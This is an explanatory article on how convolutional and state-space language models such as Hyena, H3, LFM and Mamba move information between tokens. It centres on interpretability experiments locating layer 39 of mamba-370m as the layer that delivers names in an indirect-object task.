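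Training can give some paths much more weight than others. But the farthest token has only one path to the final position, so its information doesn't arrive if any layer fails to pass it on. In one of WaveNet's series of layers with doubling dilations, there is only one path from each distance.

When WaveNet generated speech without a text to follow, it could reach back only about 300 milliseconds, or two to three speech sounds. Van den Oord and colleagues partly blame this for the speech's lack of long-range coherence. They found a longer reach crucial for music, but even models with several seconds of earlier music within reach changed genre, instruments and volume from one second to the next. They judged this by listening and did not measure how much each earlier sample mattered.

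Kalchbrenner and colleagues used gradients to measure influence in a version of ByteNet that translates from English to German. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in an input on an output. The gradients broadly matched the expected alignment between source and target words, and each character also depended strongly on the one just before it. Unlike resample ablation, a gradient doesn't show what would happen if a different word replaced the original.

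### Filters as long as the text

A convolution can also have a weight for every possible distance, so that a single layer reaches the whole text. An SSM does this if its A, B and C are the same for every token. The contribution of position j to position i then has the weight C A^(i-j) B, which depends only on the distance between them. The layer computes a convolution with the weights CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which together are called the filter.

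Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, built a layer called H3 from two SSMs of this kind. The layer computes three projections of its input, Q, K and V, and combines them like this:

output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

The shift SSM holds the last few inputs in its state, so it works as a short convolution. The diagonal SSM can keep information over the whole text. The two multiplications are gates whose values depend on the text.

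Suppose one channel stores the number that followed the letter "a". K and Q are 1 at "a" and 0 elsewhere, and V equals the number at number tokens and 0 elsewhere. The shift SSM passes on the previous token's K, and the diagonal SSM sums its inputs without decay.

| Token | Shifted K | V | Enters the state | State | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
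| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The first gate lets the 3 into the state because "a" came just before it, and the second gate releases it at the next "a". This works at any distance, even though neither filter depends on the text. But the channel only handles the key "a", so "b" needs another channel.

In tests on sequences of 20 to 30 tokens with a vocabulary of 10 to 20, two-layer H3 models scored 99.8% on associative recall and 100% on recalling the token that had followed a special marker. S4D, an earlier diagonal SSM without H3's gates, scored 86.0% and 35.6%. On ordinary web text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a transformer. Lower is better, since a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely ones.

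Hyena, which Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalises H3. A small neural network computes each filter weight from the distance it applies to, so the filter can be as long as the text without needing a separate parameter for each distance. The layer then alternates convolutions and gates. With two of each, the weight of token j at position i is

x2_i × (sum over m of h2_(i-m) × x1_m × h1_(m-j))

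where h1 and h2 are the filters and x1 and x2 the gates. The first filter brings information from j to an intermediate position m, the gate at m lets it through or blocks it, and the second filter brings it to i. The filters are fixed, but the gates make the total weight depend on the text.

A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of texts, with 20% less computation. Hyena also matched attention on recall tests. These results suggested that attention might not be necessary for language.

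### Recall needs a distance that depends on the text

In "Tim Rice wrote the words. Tim", a model can predict "Rice" by copying the word that followed the first "Tim". If each word and the full stop is one token, "Rice" is five positions before the final "Tim". A filter with a large weight at distance 5 would bring it to the final position. If there were ten more tokens between "Rice" and the final "Tim", the same filter would bring the wrong token, because it moves everything by the same distance in every text. A filter with equal weights at all distances brings "Rice" mixed with all the other tokens, and the gates and channels then have to separate it, as in the H3 example.

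In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much recall matters in real text. They trained 17 models of five kinds, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile. To find tokens that require recall, they looked for pairs of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same text. They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the", because a model could have memorised them. The second tokens of the remaining pairs made up 6.4% of the text.

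These are the perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Long convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

Researchers usually describe RWKV as a recurrent network, but Arora and colleagues show that it can also be written as a gated convolution. On average, recall tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text, accounted for 82% of the gap between the gated convolutional models and attention. The share ranged from 66% for H3 at this size to 100% for RWKV. On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a better perplexity (2.41) than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (3.43). A repeated pair is only a rough sign of recall,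 since a model may be able to guess the second token in some other way. But the models differ far less on other tokens, so a general weakness in prediction is unlikely to explain the gap.

The gates help, because the model without them did much worse on recall tokens than H3 or Hyena. But the gated models had looked as good as attention on earlier synthetic tests, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the tests' small vocabularies and single question at a fixed place. They designed a harder task, in which the model reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then gives the values for several keys, in any order. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, and the sequences were 64 to 512 tokens long.

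Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved this task at every length. Two-layer gated convolutional models did not exceed 90% accuracy unless their width was at least the sequence length. This fits the H3 example, where storing more keys requires more channels.

The width requirement comes from experiments, and the accompanying theorem doesn't prove that it is unavoidable. The theorem shows that a gated convolutional model with fixed filters can solve the task with a number of layers that grows only slowly with sequence length, but it doesn't show that training would find such a solution. Arora and colleagues also tried only four learning rates for each architecture. Mamba's recall is sensitive to the learning rate, so a finer search might have produced better results here too.

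Making the filter depend on the text removes much of the difficulty. Arora and colleagues tested a filter with a large weight at distance j whenever the current token matched the one j positions back, and the model width needed to solve the task hardly grew with sequence length. But such filters are hard to build without letting later tokens influence earlier positions, which a language model must prevent. Mamba has another kind of text-dependent filter, defined by A_t, B_t and C_t.

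A simpler remedy is to add a few attention layers. Arora and colleagues took a minimal gated convolutional model of 354 million parameters, whose perplexity on recall tokens was 5.98, and added attention to three layers, only at positions whose token had already occurred in the text. This lowered the perplexity to 2.35, close to the pure attention model's 1.98. Attention at random positions gave 6.17, so at this size the attention had to be available where the model needed to recall something.

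### Convolution-heavy models in 2026

The convolutional language models from the company Liquid AI also keep some attention. According to its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), most layers in the LFM2 family are gated short convolutions:

output = W (C × conv(B × h))

Here h, B and C are projections of the layer's input, and W is the output projection. The gates B and C depend on the text, but only the convolution, which has a width of 3, combines more than one position. LFM2-2.6B has 22 of these layers, which together reach 45 positions. It also has 8 attention layers.

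Liquid AI chose this design with an automated search that tested candidate models for quality, speed and memory use on a phone and a laptop. The search also included SSMs and other recurrent layers. Once a model had a few attention layers for long-range retrieval, adding recurrent layers did not improve overall quality within the same speed and memory limits. This is weaker evidence about larger models on servers, where the limits are different.

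The design is still in use. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) introduced the largest member of the follow-up LFM2.5 family in October 2026, with 24 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a new generation that followed two weeks later. It has 13 convolutional layers of width 7, five attention layers limited to a window of 256 tokens, and six with no such limit. The convolutions alone reach 79 positions. Together with the windowed attention, they reach about 1,350, while the text model accepts up to 256,000 tokens. Information from further back must pass through at least one of the six unrestricted attention layers to reach the final position.

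Purely recurrent models also still have trouble with retrieval. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models with up to 8 billion parameters could not reliably retrieve a birth year from 500 tokens of text, and suggests this may be why hybrid models keep attention. He also notes that two very large models released in 2026 have added short convolutions to their attention layers.

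No published experiment appears to have used interventions to trace tokens through the LFM models or Evo 2, a large Hyena-based model of DNA. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, intervened on small Hyena and H3 models trained only on recall. For large hybrids, the closest evidence comes from models that combine attention with recurrent layers. When Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled the attention layers in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. When they kept just 15% of the attention heads (the separate units within each attention layer), retrieval remained almost perfect.

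The drop to 0% could partly reflect general damage, but the result with 15% of the heads shows that retrieval needs only a small part of the attention. Attention probably brings in distant tokens in the LFM models too, after the convolutions have combined each token with its neighbours, but confirming this would need an experiment on those models.

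## Layer 39 in mamba-370m: bringing a name to the final token

Mamba has no attention layers, so a name near the start of a prompt can reach the final position only through convolutions and recurrent states. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced names through the 48 layers of mamba-370m and found that one layer, layer 39, delivers the right name to the final position. They also worked out much of how it does so.

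### The task

Their task, indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 study of GPT-2. A typical prompt is "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The correct next word is "Rebecca", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes how the model relies on attention heads at the final position that give most of their weight to "Rebecca" and copy it.

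Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mainly used prompts with three friends, because prompts with two names made the task too simple and gave misleading results. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office." and ends "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the right answer is "Lucas". They chose mamba-370m because it is the smallest Mamba model that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy on their four templates.

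The experiments used Phylliida's *Mamba Lens* library, which numbers layers from zero, so layer 39 is the 40th of 48. Each layer has 2,048 channels with 16 state entries each, so its recurrent state contains 32,768 numbers. Even if each name took 15.6 bits, as a random token does, five names would need fewer than 80 bits, so the state should have enough capacity to hold them.

"Isaac" first appears 16 positions before the final "to", and the convolutions of all 48 layers together reach 97 positions. In principle, the convolutions could carry the name to the end without a recurrent state, so distance alone doesn't show which route the names take.

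For resample ablation, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso altered the prompts in five ways. The table shows them with the same friends and a newcomer, Mary.

| Altered name | Names in the clean prompt | Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lucas, Isaac, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | Mary, Isaac, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | Lucas → Mary |
| Second | Isaac, Lucas, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | Isaac, Mary, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | Lucas → Mary |
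| Third | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lauren | Isaac, Lauren, Mary; Isaac, Lauren | Lucas → Mary |
| Fourth | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lucas | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Lauren, Lucas | Lauren → Isaac |
| Fifth | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lauren | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lucas | Lucas → Lauren |

Each alteration changes a single token and, with it, the correct answer. If the altered name is one of the first three, the new name becomes the answer. If it is the fourth or fifth, the three friends stay the same, but the answer is a different one of them. Altering the fourth or fifth name therefore tests how the model determines which friend is missing, as well as how it carries a name.

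### Layers 0 and 39 stand out

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the layers that matter by giving one layer the corrupted input at one position. They repeated this for every layer and position, averaging over 80 prompts for each alteration. The patch changed only what that one layer received. The clean vector still passed along the residual stream, so every other layer could read the original name from it.

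Patching layer 0 or layer 39 moved the answer furthest towards the corrupted one. The other layers therefore did not make up for the change at layer 39, although they all still had access to the original name.

The result for layer 0 is harder to interpret. This layer receives the bare embedding of each token, and every later layer uses what it adds. A wrong name there can therefore affect the whole model even if layer 0 moves no information between positions. A separate test, covered in the next section, suggests that layer 0 usually doesn't need to move any.

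Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also zeroed the output of each layer in turn. This test had no corrupted prompt, so they measured the probability of the right name as a share of the total for that name and three others, two from the prompt and one from the corruption. The intact model scored 83%, while a model with no preference among the four names would score 25%. Layers 0 and 39 were again the essential ones.

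Zeroing a layer can do general damage, but zeroing most layers of mamba-370m does little harm. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeatedly removed the layer whose removal lowered accuracy least, they could remove about half of the layers with little loss, and they found the same in GPT-2 small. This makes it less likely that layer 39 matters only because zeroing any layer breaks the model. It doesn't show that the removed layers normally do nothing, since the remaining ones may compensate.

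### The convolution moves each name forward

To see how layer 39 brings a name to the final position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used cosine similarity to compare what each token adds to the layer's recurrent state with the state at every other position. The contributions that persisted came from the token after each name. In the example, "Isaac" appears to enter the state at the comma, "Lucas" at "and", and "Lauren" at "went".

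An earlier layer could have produced this pattern by copying each name into the residual stream at the next position. Layer 39's own short convolution could also have produced it, by passing on the previous token. To tell these apart, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the terms of the convolution separately. At the comma after "Isaac", the weighted sum is

c = w_0 × (input at the comma) + w_1 × (input at "Isaac") + w_2 × (input at "Friends")

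The term for the token three positions back is missing because its weight is always zero in this model. If an earlier layer had already copied the name forward, the name would be in the comma's own input, and corrupting the w_0 term would change the answer. If layer 39 shifts the name forward, corrupting the w_1 term should change the answer.

The effect came from the w_1 term at the position after the altered name, so layer 39's own convolution performs the shift. An automated search also found this shift in layer 39. It started from a reduced set of connections between layers, then tested the parts inside each layer one by one and discarded those that made almost no difference. The remaining circuit still answered 88% of new prompts correctly.

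It isn't clear how this shifted write helps the model. Joining a name to the next token could be useful in some tasks, but here that token is often a comma or "and". The shift also appears in the cosine plots for entities other than names. For names of several tokens, the plots always show a line just after the first token, before the name is complete. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that other layers may handle the rest of the name. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of shift in a different Mamba model on another task (described in a later section), so it isn't specific to these prompts.

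### From the state to the final position

Once a name is in the state, layer 39 could read it out at any later token. For example, it might add the name to the residual stream at "gave", and a later layer could then move it to "to". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested this by replacing the state. They ran the layer on the clean prompt up to some position, substituted the state that the corrupted prompt produces at that position, and let the layer continue. The states at all later positions are then computed from the corrupted one.

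The substitution can't have any effect before the altered name, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. The effect began one token after the altered name, as expected from the shift, and continued to the final position. Corrupting layer 39's state after "gave" still changed the answer, so the layer had not finished reading out the name at that token. Its state still holds information that the model needs when it reaches the last token.

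When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched layer 39's output at one position at a time, only patching the final position had an effect. This test matters because the layer adds an output to the residual stream at every token, and the eight layers after it could have moved useful information from earlier positions to the end.

Patching one position at a time can miss duplicated information, such as an answer carried at both "gave" and "necklace". A separate analysis of the connections between layers made it possible to cut many positions at once.

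The analysis used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection without running the model separately for each one. For a connection from one layer to a later one, it multiplies the difference between the sending layer's corrupted and clean outputs by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the receiving layer's input. If the outputs differ by 0.5 and the logit difference falls by 2 for each unit of change, the estimate is a drop of 1. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso calculated a separate score for each position. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that gave at least 85% accuracy and patched all the others.

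In this reduced circuit, layer 39 sends its output at the final position to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47, and also directly to the model's output. But the circuit also included connections from layer 39 at other positions. At "gave", for instance, there were connections to seven of the eight later layers. Their scores were very low, and removing every connection from layer 39 outside the final position made little difference:

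| Connections kept from layer 39 | Accuracy | Normalised logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the reduced circuit | 85.2% | 0.877 |
| Only those at the final position | 83.8% | 0.873 |

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest two reasons the search kept connections that matter so little. The connections may be mostly spurious, or the model may have a backup that takes over when they are removed. Either way, the circuit does almost as well when layer 39 can write only to the final position. The test started from a circuit whose accuracy was already about 11 percentage points below the full model's, so the other positions might contribute somewhat more in the full model.

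### Swapping one name for another

To find out how layer 39 represents a name, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried to change the name without a corrupted run. They collected the inputs to the layer's SSM, after the convolution and the SiLU, over a large set of prompts. Because of the shift, they took these values from the position after each name. They then averaged 50 to 100 values for each combination of name and place in the prompt.

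To turn "Lucas" into "Mary", they subtracted one average and added the other:

new input = old input - average for Lucas + average for Mary

For example, suppose the input is (2, 5), the average for Lucas is (2, 1), and the average for Mary is (-1, 1). The new input is (-1, 5). The first number has changed from Lucas's value to Mary's, and the second, which doesn't depend on the name, is still 5.

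This gave the new name a higher logit than the original one more than 95% of the time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also tried replacing the input with the average for the new name. That worked less well, perhaps because it erases everything else at that position. In the example, the input would become (-1, 1), and the 5 would be lost.

The averages come from many different prompts, so they would be unlikely to work if the representation of "Lucas" changed a lot with the surrounding words. The result suggests that the model represents names linearly, meaning that a name contributes roughly the same vector each time and that this vector adds to whatever else is there. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had expected this because the state update only rescales the old state and adds something new to it.

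However, the experiment is less direct evidence about the state. Layer 39 computes its step size, B_t and C_t from the same input, so the swap can change how strongly the layer writes the name and where in the state it goes, as well as what it writes. A test of the state itself would subtract and add vectors directly in the state. The success criterion was also fairly lenient because it compared only two names, so the new name could become more likely than the original without becoming the model's most likely next token.

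The swap also confirms that layer 39 writes the name into its state mainly at the token after the name. It changes the SSM input only at that token and leaves the input at the name itself unchanged. If layer 39 also stored much of the name at its original position, the old name would still be in the state and would interfere with the new one.

An average taken at one of the first three name positions also worked well at the other two. For example, the average for "John" as the third name could replace the average for "John" as the first. Layer 39 may store no information about the order of the names, or it may store the order, with other parts of the model correcting the mismatch.

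The fourth and fifth names, which repeat earlier ones, were much less compatible with the first three. Layer 39 therefore seems to receive a different vector for a repeated name than for a new one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that some earlier layer must already have mixed tokens, which the next section examines.

A difference like this could help the model find the missing friend. Suppose the first mention of a name adds 1 to some entry of the state and the second mention subtracts 1. Isaac and Lauren would cancel out and Lucas would be left with 1, so the model could read the answer from the state. This is one possibility, and none of these experiments tests it. How later layers turn layer 39's output into a prediction is also unknown.

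### What kind of bottleneck layer 39 is

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call layer 39 a key bottleneck. This could mean that the model can't do the task without layer 39, that layer 39 is enough to determine the answer, or just that it has a larger effect than other layers.

There is good evidence that the model needs layer 39. Corrupting the layer's input, its state or its output at the final position changes the answer, and so does zeroing its output. But a layer can be necessary without delivering anything to the final position. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found this in hybrid models whose recurrent layers use linear attention. Removing the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even though every ordinary attention layer could still read the stored pairs directly. The removed layers had helped guide the later search. In mamba-370m, zeroing can't distinguish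 layer 39 from layer 0, so the claim that layer 39 delivers the name depends on the tests of its state and output.

Layer 39 can't do the task by itself. The name-swapping experiment usually changed the answer by changing a single vector inside the layer, but the rest of the model was running normally. In the reduced circuit, almost every earlier layer connects to layer 39 at each of the five names. Seven earlier layers also connect to it at the final position, where they may help determine what it reads from its state.

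Tests of sufficiency can also be too easy to pass. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example in mamba-130m, a 24-layer model, after fine-tuning on two artificial tasks. The experiment replaced the vector at the answer position in a corrupted run with the one from a clean run. After layer 22, with only one layer left, this recovered about 98% of the difference between the two runs on both tasks. After layer 23 it recovered the whole difference, which was inevitable because no layers remained to add other information. A vector that late at that position contains nearly everything the prediction depends on, whichever layer put it there. The name-swapping experiment is more informative because it changes only layer 39's input at a position well before the end.

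Layer 39 also has one of the two largest effects of any single layer, but the name could still reach the final token by another route. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied how Mamba-2 responds to boundary tokens such as line breaks. They used a probe to find the heads, or groups of channels, that responded most strongly. Removing those heads had a large effect, but removing an almost entirely different set had an effect at least as large. The equivalent test here would be to corrupt groups of other layers together and see whether any group matters as much as layer 39. Patching layers one at a time can't find such a group.

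*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) measured the influence of each layer in Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found it concentrated in the middle and late layers. In the smallest model, the last third of the layers had up to 11 times as much influence as the first third. A search for the most important layer is therefore likely to find a late one on many tasks, but this doesn't explain why layer 39 matters so much more than its neighbours.

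For these prompts, most of the information about the answer reaches the final position through layer 39, so it fits the definition of a bottleneck layer. All four templates have the same structure, and every name is a single token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't show that layer 39 has the same role when mamba-370m recalls a fact or copies a phone number.

### Similar experiments on other models

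No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on another recurrent model. The result that looks most like a replication is from Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who report a bottleneck at layer 40 of mamba-370m, next to layer 39, in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. In slides for the paper, they list one bottleneck for each of five Mamba models, always between 83% and 90% of the way through the layers.

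However, they use "bottleneck" to mean the layer where entropy peaks. They estimate how much different parameters in a layer contribute to the output, then calculate the entropy of these contributions, which is high when many parameters contribute about equally. This measures how contributions are spread within a layer and doesn't trace any token to the final position. A peak in entropy is also doubtful evidence of a narrow channel, since it would normally mean that the contributions are spread widely. The similar location may be a coincidence, and patching names in all five models would test this.

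Work on larger models suggests that a single dominant layer may not be typical. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt named a person, listed a phone book and asked for that person's number. Since the name came first, the model could in principle ignore the other entries. Both models still did poorly on long phone books, but marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy.

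Yarden and colleagues then ran the unmarked prompt, but at the ten digits of the right number they used the step sizes the model had computed for the marked prompt. This patch raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompt. To locate the effect, they patched the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Accuracy rose in small steps across many early and middle layers.

This result shows that a retrieval task in a recurrent model can depend on many layers at once. It doesn't contradict the result for mamba-370m, because the experiments differed. A ten-digit number takes more storage than a name, and the phone books were much longer than the prompts about friends. Yarden and colleagues' patches also changed how strongly the layers stored the digits, whereas Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's changed which name the layers stored.

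In hybrid models, a few late layers do supply the answer, but they are mostly attention layers. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find Alice before it can locate the ball. They copied the vector at the final position from one story into another, where Alice was somewhere else, and repeated this at the input of every layer.

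If the copied vector identifies Alice but doesn't yet contain her location, the model should retrieve her location from the new story and output it. If the vector already contains the answer, the model should output her location in the old story. The final position receives the answer at the layer where the output switches from the new location to the old one.

In all twelve models that Kale and colleagues tested, this change happened mainly at layers with attention. Only four of Nemotron-H's 52 layers are attention layers, but they accounted for 95% of the change on one task and 86% on another. Recurrent layers carried Alice's identity forward until an attention layer used it to find her location.

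Recurrent layers could sometimes supply an answer as well. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the states of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in some of the hybrids. Neither the hybrids' design nor their training explained why only some showed this effect.

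## Testing whether tokens were mixed before layer 39

Layer 39 brings the right name to the final position, but the vectors it reads have already passed through 39 other layers, each with its own short convolution and recurrent state. Layer 39 would be a bottleneck whether or not those layers had mixed information between tokens. In the prompt about Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, they may have processed each token separately, so that the vector at the second "Isaac" describes only that name, or they may have compared the names, so that the vector also contains the information that "Isaac" appeared earlier.

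Suppose layer 39 adds up what it receives from the five names. Each mention of a name adds 1, unless an earlier layer has mixed the tokens and detected the repeated names, in which case a second mention subtracts 1.

| Names in the prompt | Totals without earlier mixing | Totals with earlier mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac, Lucas, Lauren; Lauren, Isaac | Isaac 2, Lucas 1, Lauren 2 | Isaac 0, Lucas 1, Lauren 0 |
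| Isaac, Lucas, Lauren; Lauren, Lucas | Isaac 1, Lucas 2, Lauren 2 | Isaac 1, Lucas 0, Lauren 0 |

Later layers can identify the missing friend from the lowest total in the first case and the highest in the second. Changing the fifth name from "Isaac" to "Lucas" changes the answer from Lucas to Isaac in both cases, so corrupting layer 39's input can't distinguish between them.

### Corrupting the input to every convolution

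Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested for earlier mixing by removing the layers' ability to mix tokens. They replaced the convolution's input at every position with the values from the corrupted run. In a Mamba layer the convolution comes before the SSM, so the SSM also built its state from corrupted values, and a single patch affected both routes between tokens. The patch covers all positions at once, whereas the knockouts that Endy and colleagues used single out one pair.

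A greedy search began with all 48 layers patched. With every layer patched, the final vector is exactly the one from the corrupted run, because the last token is the same in both prompts and everything its position receives from elsewhere is corrupted. Each step tested the layers still patched and restored the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 0.9. The search was run separately for each combination of template and altered name.

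Layer 39 was always the first layer restored, and restoring it had a large effect. Every earlier layer was still patched at that stage, so this effect didn't depend on any earlier mixing specific to the clean prompt. But restoring layer 39 alone never reached the target. Layer 15 also appeared in every minimal set, but its function is unknown. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take as strong evidence that it mostly processes each token separately. Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer joins the pieces of words that span several tokens. Every name in these prompts is a single token, so Mamba's layer 0 may also be able to do this, even though the task doesn't require it.

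The first of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's two caveats is that the patch preserves any mixing common to both prompts. Suppose the alteration changes the second name from "Lucas" to "Mary". Isaac and Lauren are the repeated names in both prompts, so if some layer marks them as repeated, the corrupted values contain the same marks as the clean ones. The test can detect the loss of these marks only when the alteration changes which names repeat, as it does for the fourth and fifth names.

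The other caveat is that the minimal set might omit layers that act on information after it has moved. For example, layer 15, once restored, could bring the first "Isaac" to the position of the second, and a later layer could compare the two there without moving anything itself.

The patch also removes more than mixing, because the convolution's sum includes the current token, weighted by w_0. A patched layer therefore loses the clean version of that token too, and only its gate still receives clean input. Layer 15 might be in every set because of something it does to each name at that name's own position. The result for layer 0 is more informative, because the model usually reached 90% accuracy without any clean input to that layer's convolution. Corrupting layer 0's whole input, including the gate's, had one of the two largest effects in the earlier experiments, so the gate may account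 for that effect.

### When two layers can do the same mixing

A greedy search can also leave out a layer that does mix tokens. Suppose two layers before layer 39, P and Q, can each mark the repeated names, and layer 39 needs only one set of marks. These are invented accuracies for such a model:

| Layers with clean convolution input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| P, Q or both | 2% |
| 39 | 60% |
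| 39 and P | 93% |
| 39 and Q | 92% |
| 39, P and Q | 94% |

The search restores layer 39, then P, and stops at 93%. Q looks unused because it isn't in the minimal set, but in the intact model it marks every repeated name, just as P does. Q scored 92% in the search, which the minimal set doesn't record. With slightly different prompts, the two scores might be reversed, and the search would then keep Q and leave out P.

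Corrupting one layer at a time in the intact model can also miss layers that matter. Corrupting layer P alone lowers accuracy from 94% to 92%, and corrupting layer Q alone lowers it to 93%, but corrupting both lowers it to 60%.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They show that searches that start from a clean model and remove connections, the reverse of the search in mamba-370m, also keep only one branch of an OR gate. Which branch they keep depends on the order of the search. In GPT-2 small, they found that the OR gates for the names task almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

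Redundancy of this kind seems to be common. In very small networks trained on logical functions, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternative circuits in three pretrained transformers answering two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step only. This usually changed the model's answer to the first step's answer, for example from Scar to Simba. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

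In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model's initial confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

A layer's presence in the minimal sets is therefore better evidence than its absence. Layer 15 appears for every template and alteration, which suggests that no other layer can fully replace it. An equally good substitute would probably have taken its place in at least one set, but a slightly weaker backup could exist and never appear. Layer 0's absence from most sets shows that the model can work without clean input to that layer's convolution, but layer 0 may still mix tokens in the intact model.

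Trying every subset of 48 layers would take about 281 trillion tests, but trying every subset of 12 candidate layers, as in Yavuz's experiment, would take only 4,096. Another check that needs fewer tests is to repeat the search with one chosen layer kept corrupted throughout. In the invented example, a second search with P corrupted would reach 92% with Q, revealing that Q is a backup for P.

### The same name in two places

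The name-swapping experiment gives a different kind of evidence. The average inputs to layer 39's SSM just after the first three names were interchangeable, but those after the fourth and fifth were much less compatible with them. Layer 39's own convolution might have caused this by picking up nearby words, such as the full stop before the fourth name. The convolution's reach is too short for that to be the whole explanation, as this template shows:

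"When Isaac, Lucas and Lauren arrived at the office, Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to"

Assume that layers 0 to 38 never mix tokens. The vector that reaches layer 39 at each position then depends only on the token there. Because its fourth weight is always zero, layer 39's convolution combines only three positions. At the token after a name, these are the name and its two neighbours:

| Name | Tokens that the convolution combines |
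|---|---|
| First | When, NAME, comma |
| Second | comma, NAME, and |
| Third | and, NAME, arrived |
| Fourth | comma, NAME, and |
| Fifth | and, NAME, gave |

The second and fourth rows are identical. If tokens were not mixed before layer 39 and "Lauren" appears in both places, the convolution receives the same three vectors each time and must give the SSM the same input. If the SSM's inputs differ, some earlier layer has brought in information from outside these three tokens.

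Ensign and Garriga-Alonso base their argument on the third and fifth names instead. The windows for these names differ slightly because different verbs follow them. But the first three names also have different neighbours and are still interchangeable, so the verb is unlikely to explain the difference. In the other three templates, a full stop comes before the fourth name, so the cleanest test would compare the second and fourth names in "When" prompts alone.

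The swaps also didn't all test the same change. Swaps at the first three names put in a new name, which became the right answer. Swaps at the fourth and fifth put in the friend who had been the right answer, so a different friend was now missing. A lower success rate at the fourth and fifth names could partly mean that the second kind of change is harder to make.

Even if the argument holds, the mixing it proves could be very simple. In the "When" prompt, the comma before the second name follows "Isaac", and the comma before the fourth follows "office". A single earlier convolution that added the previous word to each comma would make the two positions differ, without any layer having compared the names. The fourth and fifth names also differ from the others in two ways, because they are repeats and they come in the second half of the prompt. Putting a new name in the second half would show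 which difference matters.

### Which earlier layers feed layer 39

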